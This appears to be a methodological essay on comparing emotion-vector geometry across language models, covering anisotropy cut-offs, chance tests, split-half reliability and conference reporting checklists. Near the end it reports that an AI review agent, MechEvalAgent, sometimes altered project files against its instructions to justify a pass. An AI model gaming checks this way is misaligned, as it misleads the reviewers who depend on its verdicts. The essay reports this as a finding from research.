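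The comparisons between extraction procedures need the same check. Jeong describes the correlation of 0.091 between Mistral's passage and story tables as below typical chance variation, but reports no chance distribution. The story tables leave out "neutral", so the comparison covers 20 emotions, and the standard deviation of the chance correlation is about 0.08 if a is zero. A correlation of 0.091 is then compatible with two unrelated tables, and so are the values of 0.019 and 0.033 from changing the story settings.

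Shuffling all the labels tests only whether two tables have anything in common. Any two models that separate pleasant from unpleasant emotions would probably pass. A stricter test shuffles labels only within groups, so "happy" can swap with "proud" but not with "gloomy". If the real score still exceeds the shuffled ones, the models also share distinctions within the groups. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles when the items come in clusters, because free shuffling assumes all items are interchangeable.

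Comparing every pair among twelve models also means running 66 tests, and about three would pass at the 5% level by chance if no models were related. Gröger and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. If only one of the 66 pairs were related, its p-value would have to be below 0.05/66, or about 0.0008, to pass. The lowest possible p-value with 200 shuffles is about 0.005, so such a study needs several thousand shuffles.

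### When the layer search does not matter

Jeong's rule for choosing a layer uses only the cosines among a model's own emotion vectors. Shuffling the emotion labels does not change the average cosine, so the rule would pick the same layer after every shuffle. Searching over layers therefore does not raise the chance level, and it is enough to run the test at the chosen layers. The rule may still pick a poor layer, but it does not favour layers that happen to match another model.

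Choosing the pair of layers with the highest similarity depends on which items correspond, so each shuffled run must repeat the choice. The same applies if a researcher tries several neighbourhood sizes, token positions or similarity measures and reports whichever gives the best match.

### High scores and low scores

A chance test can often replace an anisotropy cut-off for detecting falsely high scores. If a shared offset pushes the cosines between matching vectors up to 0.98, it does the same for mismatched vectors, so the calibrated score falls to about zero. The test also accounts for width, sample size and the layer search, which a mean random cosine doesn't measure. Anisotropy figures are still useful for explaining why a score failed the test.

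Two models can pass the test without being very similar. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) compared the ten nearest neighbours of each item in a vision model and a language model. The overlap was 0.135 among 1,024 items and 0.008 among 15 million. The second figure is about 12,000 times the chance level, yet the models disagreed on more than 99% of neighbours. Among more items, the nearest ones are much closer, so the comparison tests finer distinctions.

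Koepke and colleagues therefore also compared models of the same kind, such as two language models. Their overlaps stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. These comparisons give an estimate of how high a score can realistically get, which a chance test does not provide.

A chance test cannot show whether a low score, such as those of Gemma-3 1B base, comes from a real difference or from noise. Shuffling destroys the correspondence between items but leaves the noise in place, so the chance distribution can look the same in both cases. A p-value below 0.05 would show that Gemma's table has something in common with the others, but not why the correlation is 0.2 rather than 0.8. Distinguishing a real difference from noise requires an estimate of the table's reliability.

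## Choosing a cut-off above which a similarity result is called unreliable

Jeong's suggested cut-off, an anisotropy of about 0.95, is easy to apply because measuring anisotropy takes only twenty sentences per model. But the cut-off makes sense only if anisotropy predicts how noisy a model's emotion table is, and the twelve models provide little evidence that it does.

### The evidence for 0.95

| Models | Anisotropy | Similarity scores |
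|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B base | 0.997 | 0.17 to 0.25 with all eleven others |
| Gemma-3 1B instruct | 0.982 | 0.53 to 0.63 with the five other instruct models |
| The ten models of the other five families | 0.491 to 0.854 | 0.74 or more with each other |

No model lies between 0.854 and 0.982, so any cut-off in that gap would sort the models identically. The data therefore support 0.90 or 0.97 just as well as 0.95. The gap is also wider than it looks, because by the length formula the deviations are 41% as long as the offset at 0.854 and 14% as long at 0.982.

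Both models above the cut-off belong to the Gemma-3 1B family, which is the smallest and narrowest in the study and the only one with invalid values in fp16. The layer chosen for its base version is also the shallowest of the twelve relative to the model's depth. Any of these differences could contribute to the low scores.

Jeong does not apply the cut-off consistently. Jeong excludes the base model for exceeding 0.95 but calls the instruct version "borderline", although its value of 0.982 is also above the cut-off. Jeong also says the base model exceeds 0.95 at every reference layer, but reports elsewhere that the values at 50% and 75% depth are missing because of the numerical failure.

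A chart of the instruct models adds a second cut-off, an "inclusion threshold" at a similarity of 0.7. All ten pairs without Gemma are above it, and all five pairs with Gemma are below it. Choosing models by this threshold would be circular, because a study that drops the dissimilar models will always find that the rest are similar.

### Whether noise explains Gemma's low scores

Jeong's evidence for noise is that the base model's eleven scores cluster tightly around 0.21. But the other models resemble one another, so the eleven scores are not independent evidence.

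Suppose the other models' tables correlate at 0.83 because each combines a shared pattern with some variation of its own. A new table that correlates weakly with the shared pattern will correlate weakly with every model's table. If its correlation with the pattern is 0.23, its scores will average 0.21, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 from the models' own variation. The base model's scores against the other five base models are 0.171, 0.212, 0.236, 0.241 and 0.252, also with a standard deviation of 0.03. A reliable table that arranges the emotions differently would therefore produce this cluster as easily as a noisy one.

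The spread of the base model's cosines doesn't settle the matter either. Gemma-3 1B base has the highest spread of the twelve, although the paper says it combines high anisotropy with a low spread, which is how the paper describes an immature representation. Noise could produce such a high spread only if it were confined to a few directions.

The steering results suggest that the vectors contain some information about emotion. When Jeong added the base model's emotion vectors to its activations at high strength, the model repeated single words such as "contemplation" or "assault". If the "reflective" vector produced "contemplation" and the "hostile" vector produced "assault", the vectors are not just noise. The steering samples are public, so anyone could check this.

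Numerical precision is another possible explanation, which a rerun in fp32 would test. The instruct version's scores of 0.53 to 0.63 are far above chance even though its anisotropy is above the cut-off, so a flagged score can still be informative.

### Why anisotropy does not measure noise

Jeong measures anisotropy on uncentred activations, but the emotion vectors are centred. A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose every activation contains the same offset of length 10, a part of length 1 that depends on the emotion, and a part of length 2 that depends on the passage. If all these parts are perpendicular, and neutral sentences deviate from the offset by as much as the passages do, the mean random cosine is 100/(100 + 1 + 4), or 0.95.

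Averaging ten passages per emotion divides the squared length of the passage part by ten, from 4 to 0.4. After centring, the emotion's share of the variance is 1/(1 + 0.4), or 71%. The table shows what happens when one quantity changes at a time:

| Change | Mean random cosine | Emotion's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 71% |
| Offset of 100 instead of 10 | 0.9995 | 71% |
| 40 passages per emotion instead of 10 | 0.95 | 91% |
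| Passage part of length 4 instead of 2 | 0.85 | 38% |

A larger offset raises the anisotropy but doesn't add noise to the emotion vectors. Using more passages reduces that noise and leaves the anisotropy unchanged. In the last row, the noise has doubled and the anisotropy has fallen, so the noisiest version would pass a cut-off of 0.95. High anisotropy may still accompany noise in real models, but that needs separate evidence.

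The multilingual models give a similar warning. For the six representative models, Holmström and colleagues report these values:

| Model | Mean random cosine | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 0.67 |

A cut-off slightly above 0.95 would flag the two models with the best transfer and the one with the worst. It would also flag scores that the offset hardly affects, such as Qwen3-8B's ILO. Jeong measured anisotropy on different texts, so there is no reason to expect the same cut-off to suit both studies.

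The same study supports a cut-off on a different diagnostic, the number of principal components. When PCA kept only two components, the language probes failed on them, but in BLOOM-560M, where PCA kept 20, probe accuracy never fell below 77%. This is independent evidence that GMM dominance is untrustworthy when PCA keeps two components. But the probe results cover only the 98% variance threshold, and at 90% the same cut-off would class BLOOM-560M as unreliable.

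### Splitting the passages in half

A more direct approach is to measure each table's reliability. For Jeong's data, this would take five steps:

1. Randomly divide the passages for each emotion into two halves.
2. Compute the emotion vectors and the table of cosines separately for each half, at the same layer.
3. Correlate the two tables.
4. Repeat with many random divisions and average the correlations. The result is the split-half correlation, r_half.
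5. Estimate the reliability of the table from all the passages with the Spearman–Brown formula, r = 2r_half / (1 + r_half).

The last step is needed because each half is noisier than the full table, having only half as many passages. For example, a split-half correlation of 0.60 gives a reliability of 0.75. Jeong's public emotion vectors are already averaged over passages, so splitting them into halves would require running the passages through the models again, which is quick for a model with a billion parameters.

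The attenuation formula, the earlier rule for noisy tables, then gives an expected score equal to the true correlation times √(r_A r_B). The next table assumes that the other model's reliability is 0.9. This is plausible for the other five families, whose base and instruct versions correlate at 0.92 to 0.985.

| Reliability of Gemma's table | Expected score if the true correlation is 1 | Expected score if it is 0.83 | True correlation implied by a score of 0.21 |
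|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.84 |

Noise can explain the base model's whole deficit only if the model's reliability is about 0.07. A reliability of 0.6 would mean that the model really does arrange emotions differently from the others. For the instruct version, whose similarity to the other instruct models averages 0.575, a reliability of about 0.53 would be enough to explain the gap.

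*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) used this reasoning to interpret low correlations between language models. The study measured how irrelevant text in a prompt affected each model's results on each question, and found that these effects were almost uncorrelated between models. On the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the split-half correlation was at least 0.60 for each of the eight models, so the reliabilities were at least 0.75. A true correlation of 0.30 would still have appeared as 0.22 or more, so noise alone could not explain the near-zero correlations.

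Reliability also affects which pairs look most similar. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) reports that in some brain areas with low to moderate reliability, people's scans matched an artificial model better than they matched each other. A comparison between two people contains noise from both, whereas the model's table has almost none. If every scan has a reliability of 0.5, two people with identical representations would correlate at 0.5, but each would correlate with a matching noiseless table at 0.71. Similarly, a language model may score higher with one model than with another only because that model's table has less noise.

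### Correcting a score for unreliability

The attenuation formula can also be used in reverse, to correct the observed agreement between models for each model's measured reliability. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, compared how 14 small language models arrange the directions that separate true from false statements in different categories of fact. All 91 pairs of models agreed to some extent, and the mean agreement was 0.798 after this correction.

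The correction becomes unstable when reliability is low. Suppose Gemma's estimated reliability is 0.1, give or take 0.07. A score of 0.21 would then imply a true correlation anywhere from 0.54 to 1.28, and correlations above 1 are impossible. The corrected number is useless at this level, and researchers should call the comparison unresolved.

*Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) measured the effects of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, on two halves of its evaluation texts. Its rules classify an effect as reliable if the split-half correlation is at least 0.6, attenuated from 0.3 to 0.6, and unresolvable below 0.3. When an effect is unresolvable, the paper does not interpret a small correlation as a lack of association.

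The split-half cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.6 are also round numbers, but unlike an anisotropy cut-off of 0.95, they let a reader calculate how much noise would lower an observed correlation. By the Spearman–Brown formula, they correspond to reliabilities of 0.46 and 0.75. A true correlation of 0.83 with a noiseless table would therefore appear as 0.56 at the lower cut-off and 0.72 at the higher one.

The formula assumes that the errors in the two tables are independent, which is doubtful when every model processes the same passages. If the passages for "sad" all happen to mention rain, every model's table may place "sad" close to other emotions whose passages mention rain. Dividing the passages differently cannot reveal an error that all of them share. But if only some passages mention rain, a researcher can avoid the problem by correlating model A's table from one half of the passages with model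 B's table from the other half. The researcher then divides this correlation by the square root of the product of the two models' split-half correlations. If the split-half correlations are 0.82 and 0.05 and the correlation across halves is 0.17, the estimate is 0.17 / √(0.82 × 0.05), or 0.84.

This version doesn't need the Spearman–Brown formula because every number in it comes from half the passages. Mixing half-set and full-set numbers causes errors. For example, *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* divides a correlation based on all its texts by reliabilities based on half of them, which tends to overcorrect. The paper therefore warns that the adjusted value is not a calibrated estimate.

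High reliability doesn't prove that a table is right. If fp16 overflow distorts the same coordinate in the same way for every passage, both halves will contain the distortion and agree with each other. The fp32 rerun is therefore necessary even if Gemma's table is reliable.

### Splitting the coordinates instead

Splitting passages requires several texts per item, which many studies don't have. *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) proposes a score, Shesha, that needs only one vector per item. The method randomly divides the vectors' coordinates into two halves, computes a table of cosine distances between items from each half, and takes the Spearman correlation between the two tables. The score is the average correlation over 30 random divisions. A score near 1 means that the two halves rank pairs of items in nearly the same order.

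Shesha would not settle the Gemma case, even though it resembles split-half reliability, because both halves of the coordinates come from the same passages. If a few odd passages pull "sad" towards "angry", the shift will probably show up in both halves. The two tables can then agree closely even though fresh passages would give a different result. In a test on artificial data, Shesha had a correlation of 0.997 with the proportion of signal, but the noise was spread evenly over all directions. Raju states that Shesha is not a noise ceiling and sets no limit on how similar two models can be.

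The Shesha score also depends on the coordinate system. In one demonstration, rotating the vectors reduced it from 0.903 to almost zero, while the CKA between the original and rotated vectors was exactly 1. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so two models with the same geometry could get very different scores.

A cut-off on Shesha could keep questionable models and remove good ones. Across 170 vision models, Shesha tended to be higher when a single direction held more of the variance (mean correlation 0.39), and such dominance can distort CKA. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, Meta's DINOv2 models ranked second of 36 families for estimated transfer to the task but last for Shesha.

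Shesha suits studies that use only some of a model's coordinates, such as classifiers trained on selected neurons. Raju also describes a variant that splits repeated observations but does not test it. This variant is closer to what Gemma requires.

### Testing a cut-off on known answers

A researcher can check a proposed cut-off by damaging good data in controlled ways. Llama 3.2 3B would be a reasonable starting point because its emotion table agrees with those of the other four non-Gemma families. The researcher would damage its passage activations step by step, recomputing the table each time and correlating the new table with the original.

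Adding a shared offset would raise the anisotropy but leave the centred table unchanged, apart from rounding. A cut-off on anisotropy would therefore need support from simulations of other kinds of damage, such as rounding the activations to fp16 after adding the offset, or stretching a few directions until they dominate. If the similarity collapsed at around 0.95 in these simulations, the cut-off would have a basis. Jeong reports no such simulations.

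Vicidomini shows how such a test can correct a mistaken interpretation. In an earlier analysis, the output of the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, seemed to start pointing against the truth direction one layer after that direction was clearest. Vicidomini suspected that this result depended on which layer was used to fit the direction, and fixed a criterion for deciding this before running the new test. The criterion gave the right answers on artificial data with known effects. In the real models, the reversal moved whenever the fitting layer changed, so the original interpretation was wrong.

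Researchers can also check whether the diagnostic predicts a result outside the similarity analysis. For emotion vectors, they could hold back some passages and assign each to the emotion with the closest vector. Guessing among 21 emotions would be right about 5% of the time. If accuracy were high in ten models and near 5% in Gemma-3 1B base, that would support excluding that model. High accuracy would be less conclusive, because the vectors can separate 21 emotions even if the measured distances between them are noisy. Holmström and colleagues are similarly cautious about transfer, which they use as a functional check rather than a measure of the true amount of sharing between languages.

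### What exclusion does to the conclusions

Excluding models above an anisotropy cut-off tends to remove small ones. Across Jeong's twelve models, anisotropy and parameter count have a Spearman correlation of −0.82, or about −0.69 without the two Gemma models. In a multilingual study, the same rule could remove the languages with the least training data, since Meyer and Buys found that activations for these languages tend to have higher mean cosines.

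Excluding a model therefore narrows the claim. Without Gemma, the average score among the instruct models rises from 0.75 to 0.83 and the lowest from 0.53 to 0.74. These higher scores support a shared emotion geometry across five families with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, but they provide no evidence about models with one billion parameters.

Dropping models can also change which method looks best. In the multilingual study, ANC tracked transfer much better than GMM dominance did, but its lead disappeared when Holmström and colleagues left out the OPT family. They reported both analyses, so readers can see this dependence on OPT.

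A study that wants to use a cut-off could proceed as follows:

1. Before computing any similarity between models, write down the diagnostic, the texts and layer for measuring it, the cut-off, and what will happen to flagged models.
2. Estimate each model's reliability from the study's own texts, and use anisotropy to help explain poor reliability.
3. Keep flagged models in the tables and mark them. If a low score involves an unreliable table, call it unresolved and do not count it as evidence that the models differ.
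4. Report the main result with and without the flagged models.
5. Repeat the analysis with several cut-offs.

For Jeong's study, the last step would look like this:

| Highest anisotropy allowed | Models kept | Pairs kept | Smallest model kept | Lowest similarity among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 12 | 66 | 1B | 0.17 |
| 0.99 | 11 | 55 | 1B | About 0.53 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 45 | 1.5B | 0.74 |
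| 0.84 | 8 | 28 | 1.5B | At least 0.74 |
| 0.80 | 6 | 15 | 3B | At least 0.74 |

The agreement among the other five families doesn't depend on the cut-off, since every pair of their models scores at least 0.74. The conclusion about Gemma does, because its instruct version stays in the study at a cut-off of 0.99, where it agrees only moderately with the rest, but is excluded at 0.95.

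## Should journals and conferences require these diagnostics?

Researchers can ignore Jeong's recommendation, but a journal or conference could require the diagnostics, either from every study that reports a similarity score or only from studies whose measure is sensitive to what the diagnostics detect. It could ask for the numbers alone or also impose a cut-off, such as 0.95. The evidence best supports requiring the diagnostics only for sensitive measures, with no cut-off, provided that someone checks what researchers report.

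The two kinds of requirement differ in what authors would have to report:

| Similarity score | Required only if the measure is sensitive | Required for every similarity result |
|---|---|---|
| Cosines or RSA on uncentred vectors | Mean random cosine and number of components | Both |
| RSA on centred vectors | Number of components | Both |
| Standard CKA | Number of components | Both |
| CCA | Neither | Both |

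Jeong's own study would not meet the conditional rule, because it would have to report a component count, which the paper lacks. It would not have to report the mean random cosine, because centring had already removed the offset. An exception for 16-bit arithmetic would be sensible, since a large offset can cause rounding errors in the vectors before centring.

In existing checklists, "required" usually means that authors must answer or explain. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, rejects papers without review if the checklist is missing. But authors may answer "no" with a justification, which is generally not a reason for rejection, according to the instructions reprinted in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026). ACL Rolling Review, a shared review system for language-technology conferences, has similar rules. It groups its questions under conditions such as whether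 the authors ran computational experiments, so a conditional question about similarity measures would fit the format. None of its current questions mentions anisotropy or the extraction layer, though one covers the implementation and settings of software packages.

### The case for a requirement

Readers usually cannot compute the diagnostics themselves. A table of similarity scores contains no information about the offset, and nobody can recover it from released vectors that are already centred. With an open model, a reader could repeat the extraction if the paper gives the texts, layer and token position. Outsiders cannot do this with a closed model such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Sofroniew and colleagues used to study emotion vectors.

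Authors already have the activations needed for these diagnostics. In their 2026 study of programming languages, Diera and colleagues measured anisotropy in two ways at every layer. A component count needs more text but still takes little compute. Running 100,000 tokens through a model with 8 billion parameters takes roughly 2 × 8 billion × 100,000, or 1.6 × 10¹⁵, operations. A processor that performs 100 trillion operations per second would need about 16 seconds.

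Later researchers could also pool the figures. Jeong's twelve models leave a wide gap around 0.95. Fifty papers with ten models each would probably fill it if they also reported reliability and measured anisotropy in comparable ways. Biologists faced a similar problem with microarrays, which measure the activity of many genes at once, and drew up MIAME, a list of the minimum information to report. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites MIAME as a precedent for interpretability.

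A requirement also limits authors' ability to choose which diagnostics to report after seeing their results. Suppose a team expects its models to agree and computes anisotropy only for those that don't. If half of all models exceed 0.95 whether or not they agree, high anisotropy would seem to explain about half of the disagreeing models, and readers wouldn't know that it is just as common among the agreeing ones. Requiring the figure for every model in a study would prevent this, though authors could still pick texts or token positions that give a convenient figure.

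### Objections

One objection is that researchers disagree about how to measure anisotropy, but a conference doesn't have to settle that disagreement. Holmström and colleagues acknowledge it and still recommend that studies report anisotropy. ROUGE, a common score for automatic summaries, has several implementations that give slightly different results, so ACL Rolling Review asks authors to state which version they used. Conferences could similarly ask authors to state which anisotropy measure they used, such as the mean random cosine, and which texts and layer they measured it on.

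The absence of anisotropy from a research checklist is poor evidence that it doesn't matter, because many other evaluation concerns aren't explicitly covered either. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 257 papers published between 1981 and 2024 and identified 22 recurring concerns about evaluation, including inconsistent definitions and protocols for metrics. Research checklists don't explicitly address many of the 22.

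Anisotropy also does not necessarily harm a model. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) suggests that it may reflect a kind of dimension reduction that helps large models generalise. Holmström and colleagues cite work in which anisotropy had little effect on clustering sentences, and other work in which making activations less isotropic during further training improved performance. They respond that they are concerned with anisotropy's effect on similarity measures, whether or not it is good for the model.

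That answer is sound, but readers may still treat a required diagnostic as a measure of the representation's quality. Jeong calls the representation in Gemma-3 1B base "immature" partly because of its high anisotropy, but the multilingual models with the best transfer are also highly anisotropic. Reporting the diagnostic beside the similarity scores, rather than in the general description of each model, would make its purpose clearer.

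Some similarity measures are unaffected, so a universal requirement would produce irrelevant numbers. A conditional rule avoids this but relies on authors to know how their measure behaves, and specialists can get this wrong. Holmström and colleagues, for example, blamed CKA's weak results on an offset that their own centring had removed. Authors could instead run two quick tests in 32-bit arithmetic:

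1. Add the same large vector to every activation and recompute the score. If it changes, report the mean random cosine.
2. Starting again from the original activations, stretch the largest principal component tenfold and recompute. If the score changes, report the number of components.

Readers may also trust a reported diagnostic more than they should. Lan and colleagues warn of "a false sense of rigor" when a study passes a checklist. Noisier emotion vectors can have a lower mean random cosine, as in the earlier made-up example, so a low value does not show that the vectors are reliable. Journals and conferences that require anisotropy figures should therefore also require an estimate of reliability for low similarity scores and a comparison with chance for high ones.

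A cut-off would add to this false assurance. The evidence for 0.95 is weak, but once a conference puts the number in its submission form, authors and reviewers may keep using it long after better evidence appears. Averaging over tokens raises the mean cosine, so authors could also pass by measuring single tokens, without improving anything. They would gain much less from this choice if they only had to report the mean cosine and how they obtained it.

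### Two proposals from interpretability research

Interpretability researchers have already proposed disclosure rules for other parts of their work. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, are concerned with claims that a particular part of a model causes a behaviour. They want NeurIPS and similar conferences to add five requirements to their checklists:

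1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. If it is, name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section of the main text.
4. For each core assumption, give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

This is a conditional requirement too, because papers that make no causal claims are exempt.

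To show the need for it, Lin and Liu had two people independently code 30 papers, and neither found a section dedicated to these assumptions in any of them. This evidence is limited because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, and such a section would normally be in the main text. In a smaller audit, one coder also searched the main texts of ten papers and found no dedicated section, but found partial discussion of the assumptions in six.

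The two coders often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions. They gave the same code to 57% of the papers. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for the agreement expected by chance, which works out at about 42% here:

κ = (0.57 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) = 0.26

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The coders disagreed about whether informal remarks about limitations count as disclosure. Lin and Liu argue that this disagreement also supports their proposal, since it suggests that papers do not state their assumptions clearly.

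The coders disagreed even with a written rubric, and reviewers with less guidance would probably do no better. They would have the same difficulty judging whether a paper met a vague requirement such as "discuss the effect of anisotropy." It is much easier to check whether a paper reports the mean random cosine of every model at its extraction layer.

Lin and Liu recognise that authors might fill the new sections with stock phrases. They suggest guidance to help reviewers tell substantive statements from perfunctory ones, but the low kappa shows that this could be hard. Requiring numbers makes this less of a problem, although authors can still choose an unsuitable measurement.

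Lan and colleagues would start with guidelines that researchers write, debate and revise on a shared online platform. They cite, for example, two peer-reviewed studies that contradicted each other about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed.

They want the guidelines to set only minimal requirements, justify each one, and serve as guides instead of definitive tests of correctness. They also argue that nobody should trust an audit system until researchers have tested and refined it in practice. They answer the objection that standards restrict research by saying that minimal guidelines leave room for new methods and that researchers should remove any that prove arbitrary. Reporting the mean random cosine for a cosine-based score would meet these criteria, but a cut-off of 0.95 would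 not, because nobody has yet tested it on damaged data with known answers.

### Whether checklists change what authors report

Studies of existing checklists give mixed results. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 submissions to four language-technology conferences in 2020 and 2021. The checklist required authors to state whether their paper included items such as the number of parameters in each model, but not to include them. An earlier team had checked by hand for ten of these items in 50 papers from 2018, before the checklist existed. Compared with those papers, authors reported eight of the ten items more often in accepted papers from 2020 and 2021. The rates then changed little, differing by an average of at most 2.2 percentage points between conferences.

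*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) gave a more discouraging answer. It studied a checklist for animal experiments at the journal PLOS ONE, with 1,689 manuscripts randomly divided into two groups. In one group, the journal asked authors to complete the checklist and give the page on which they had covered each item. In the other, it followed its normal procedure. The submitting authors did not know about the trial.

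PLOS ONE accepted 672 of the manuscripts. Two trained assessors scored each one without knowing its group, and a third resolved their disagreements. No paper met all 38 requirements. The median paper met 39.5% of the relevant ones with the request and 36.8% without it. Only the reporting of animal husbandry details, such as food and lighting, improved significantly. It was adequate in 74.1% of papers with the request and 52.1% without it. The request also raised the median time in the editorial office from six days to nine.

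| | Magnusson and colleagues | Hair and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Papers before and after the checklist | Random groups over the same period |
| Evidence after the checklist | Authors' own answers | Manuscripts scored by trained assessors |
| Main outcome | Share of papers reporting each item | Share of papers meeting all 38 requirements |
| Result | 8 of 10 items higher | No papers in either group |
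| Single items in the trial | Not applicable | 1 of 38 significantly higher |

The different kinds of evidence could explain much of the gap. Magnusson and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Pineau and co-authors of submissions to NeurIPS 2019. Authors said their code was available for 38.8% of submissions, but the figure fell to 27.7% when at least one reviewer had checked. Suppose half of all papers report some item both before and after a checklist is introduced. If authors overstate their reporting by the same proportion, the later, self-reported figure will be 70%, an apparent gain of 20 points. Reporting may also have improved for reasons unrelated to the checklist, and there was no control group to rule this out.

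In the conference data, submissions were generally more likely to be accepted the more items their authors marked "yes", but those with "yes" for every item were accepted less often than this trend would predict. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors ticked every box without checking their paper.

The trial was better at detecting false improvements, but its main outcome was so strict that a paper that went from meeting ten requirements to meeting 37 would still have failed. The trial could also miss small gains on individual requirements. For example, the share of papers explaining their sample size rose from 3.5% to 7.5%, which is not significant after correcting for 38 comparisons.

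A more important limitation is that nobody at the journal compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts. Hair and colleagues contrast this with ten Nature journals that made authors complete a different checklist at the first revision. Reporting in those journals improved significantly compared with other journals. The PLOS ONE trial therefore shows that requesting a long checklist is not enough, but a short, enforced requirement might still work.

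Hair and colleagues recommend using fewer checklist items and paying more attention to whether assessors can agree on them. In their trial, agreement between assessors (kappa) was 0.90 on whether the title named the animal species, but −0.03 on whether the paper specified the unit of analysis for at least one test. Checking whether a paper reports the mean random cosine would be more like checking whether the title names the species.

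*Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) examined 73,922 checklist answers from 3,214 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a major language-technology conference. Authors answered "yes" more often to questions about reproducibility than to those about ethics or social effects, which is mildly encouraging for a technical diagnostic. But in the main track, about 45% of the explanations for "no" were empty or had at most ten words, though an explanation as short as "We trained no models" can be complete.

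In 281 of the 1,809 main-track checklists (15.5%, although the paper's abstract gives 6%), authors also contradicted themselves by answering "no" to a general question and then "yes" to a question that depended on it. For example, some said that they had used or created no data, code or models, but also that they had documented them. Many authors pointed to the same section for several questions, which makes the answers harder to verify. These data cover only papers with a checklist, so they cannot show whether the checklist improved reporting.

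Jinnath and Zhao recommend that forms disable dependent questions after a "no" and reject empty explanations. For anisotropy, a form could go further and ask authors to enter figures such as the mean random cosine. An honest author would have to measure that value before entering it, whereas ticking "yes" takes no work.

### Checking papers and code automatically

Checklist answers can be wrong even when they are honest, and dishonest answers are hard to detect. In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Keita and Homan (2026) argue that conferences ask for much more than they verify. They describe a language-model assistant that compared checklist answers with the text of papers at NeurIPS 2024. Such a tool can catch an omitted number, but it cannot tell whether a printed number came from a real experiment.

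Asking volunteers to test the code has not solved this problem either. Keita and Homan cite a study of nearly 750 machine-learning papers at four security conferences. Only 40% of the papers came with code or other materials, and 44% of those materials ran successfully. Neither figure improved significantly after the conferences introduced committees to evaluate the materials.

AI agents can now do some of this work. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built MechEvalAgent, which reads an interpretability project's report, runs its code, tries to reproduce the results and tests whether they extend to new cases. They tried it on 30 projects, 20 by AI agents and ten by people. Human experts judged the same projects with the same yes-or-no checklists.

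The agent agreed with the experts on more than 80% of the judgements. It found 67 of the 87 failures the experts had found and reported 51 more. In one project, it obtained a correlation of 0.72 instead of the reported 0.66, because the original code had used only the first 20 examples and this was not disclosed. Agreement fell to about 45% when the agent could not run the code. The experts took 2.2 hours per project on average, while the agent usually took less than half an hour for AI-generated projects and about an hour for human ones.

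The comparison was small. Three of the paper's authors served as the experts, and each project had only one judge, so some of the 51 extra failures may be matters of interpretation. In early runs, the agent sometimes changed a project's files to justify a pass, against its instructions. Bai and colleagues later restricted its access to the files. They also found that yes-or-no checks work badly when the evidence is mixed, and caution that passing does not guarantee high quality.

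Anisotropy would be easier to check than most of what MechEvalAgent examined. Given the code, texts and model, an agent could recompute the mean random cosine and compare it with the reported value. It could also repeat the measurement at other token positions and on other texts to see whether the authors had chosen an unusually favourable sample. A human reviewer would still have to judge whether the texts suit the study's claim.

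Outside reviewers cannot rerun the extraction on closed models. Keita and Homan propose that an independent service observe each computation and sign a record of its results, and they have built a tool for this purpose. If a model's owner agreed to use such a service, reviewers could confirm from the record that a reported mean random cosine came from an actual run. The record would not show whether the authors had measured the right layer or used suitable texts.

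## What to print for different kinds of interpretability study

Authors have to decide which diagnostics to print beside a similarity score and which to put in a data file. Jeong's comparison of base and instruct models is a useful example because it has several very high scores and one very low one. Jeong concludes that the extra training that turns a base model into an instruct model leaves the emotion vectors almost unchanged in five model families but reorganises them in Gemma-3 1B.

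### A filled-in table for comparing models

The table covers five of the six families. Where a cell has two values, the first is for the base model. Layer numbers start at 0, and depth is the share of layers that have already run.

| Model | Layers read | Depth | Anisotropy (20 neutral sentences, uncentred) | Precision | Reliability | Similarity of base and instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
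| Gemma-3 1B | 9 and 15 of 26 | 38% and 62% | 0.997 and 0.982 | fp16 | Not reported | 0.190 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 15 of 28 | 57% | 0.830 and 0.848 | fp16 | Not reported | 0.975 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 13 and 11 of 24 | 58% and 50% | 0.854 and 0.808 | fp16 | Not reported | 0.922 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11 of 28 | 43% | 0.649 and 0.627 | fp16 | Not reported | 0.918 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 13 of 32 | 44% | 0.532 and 0.491 | fp16 | Not reported | 0.985 |

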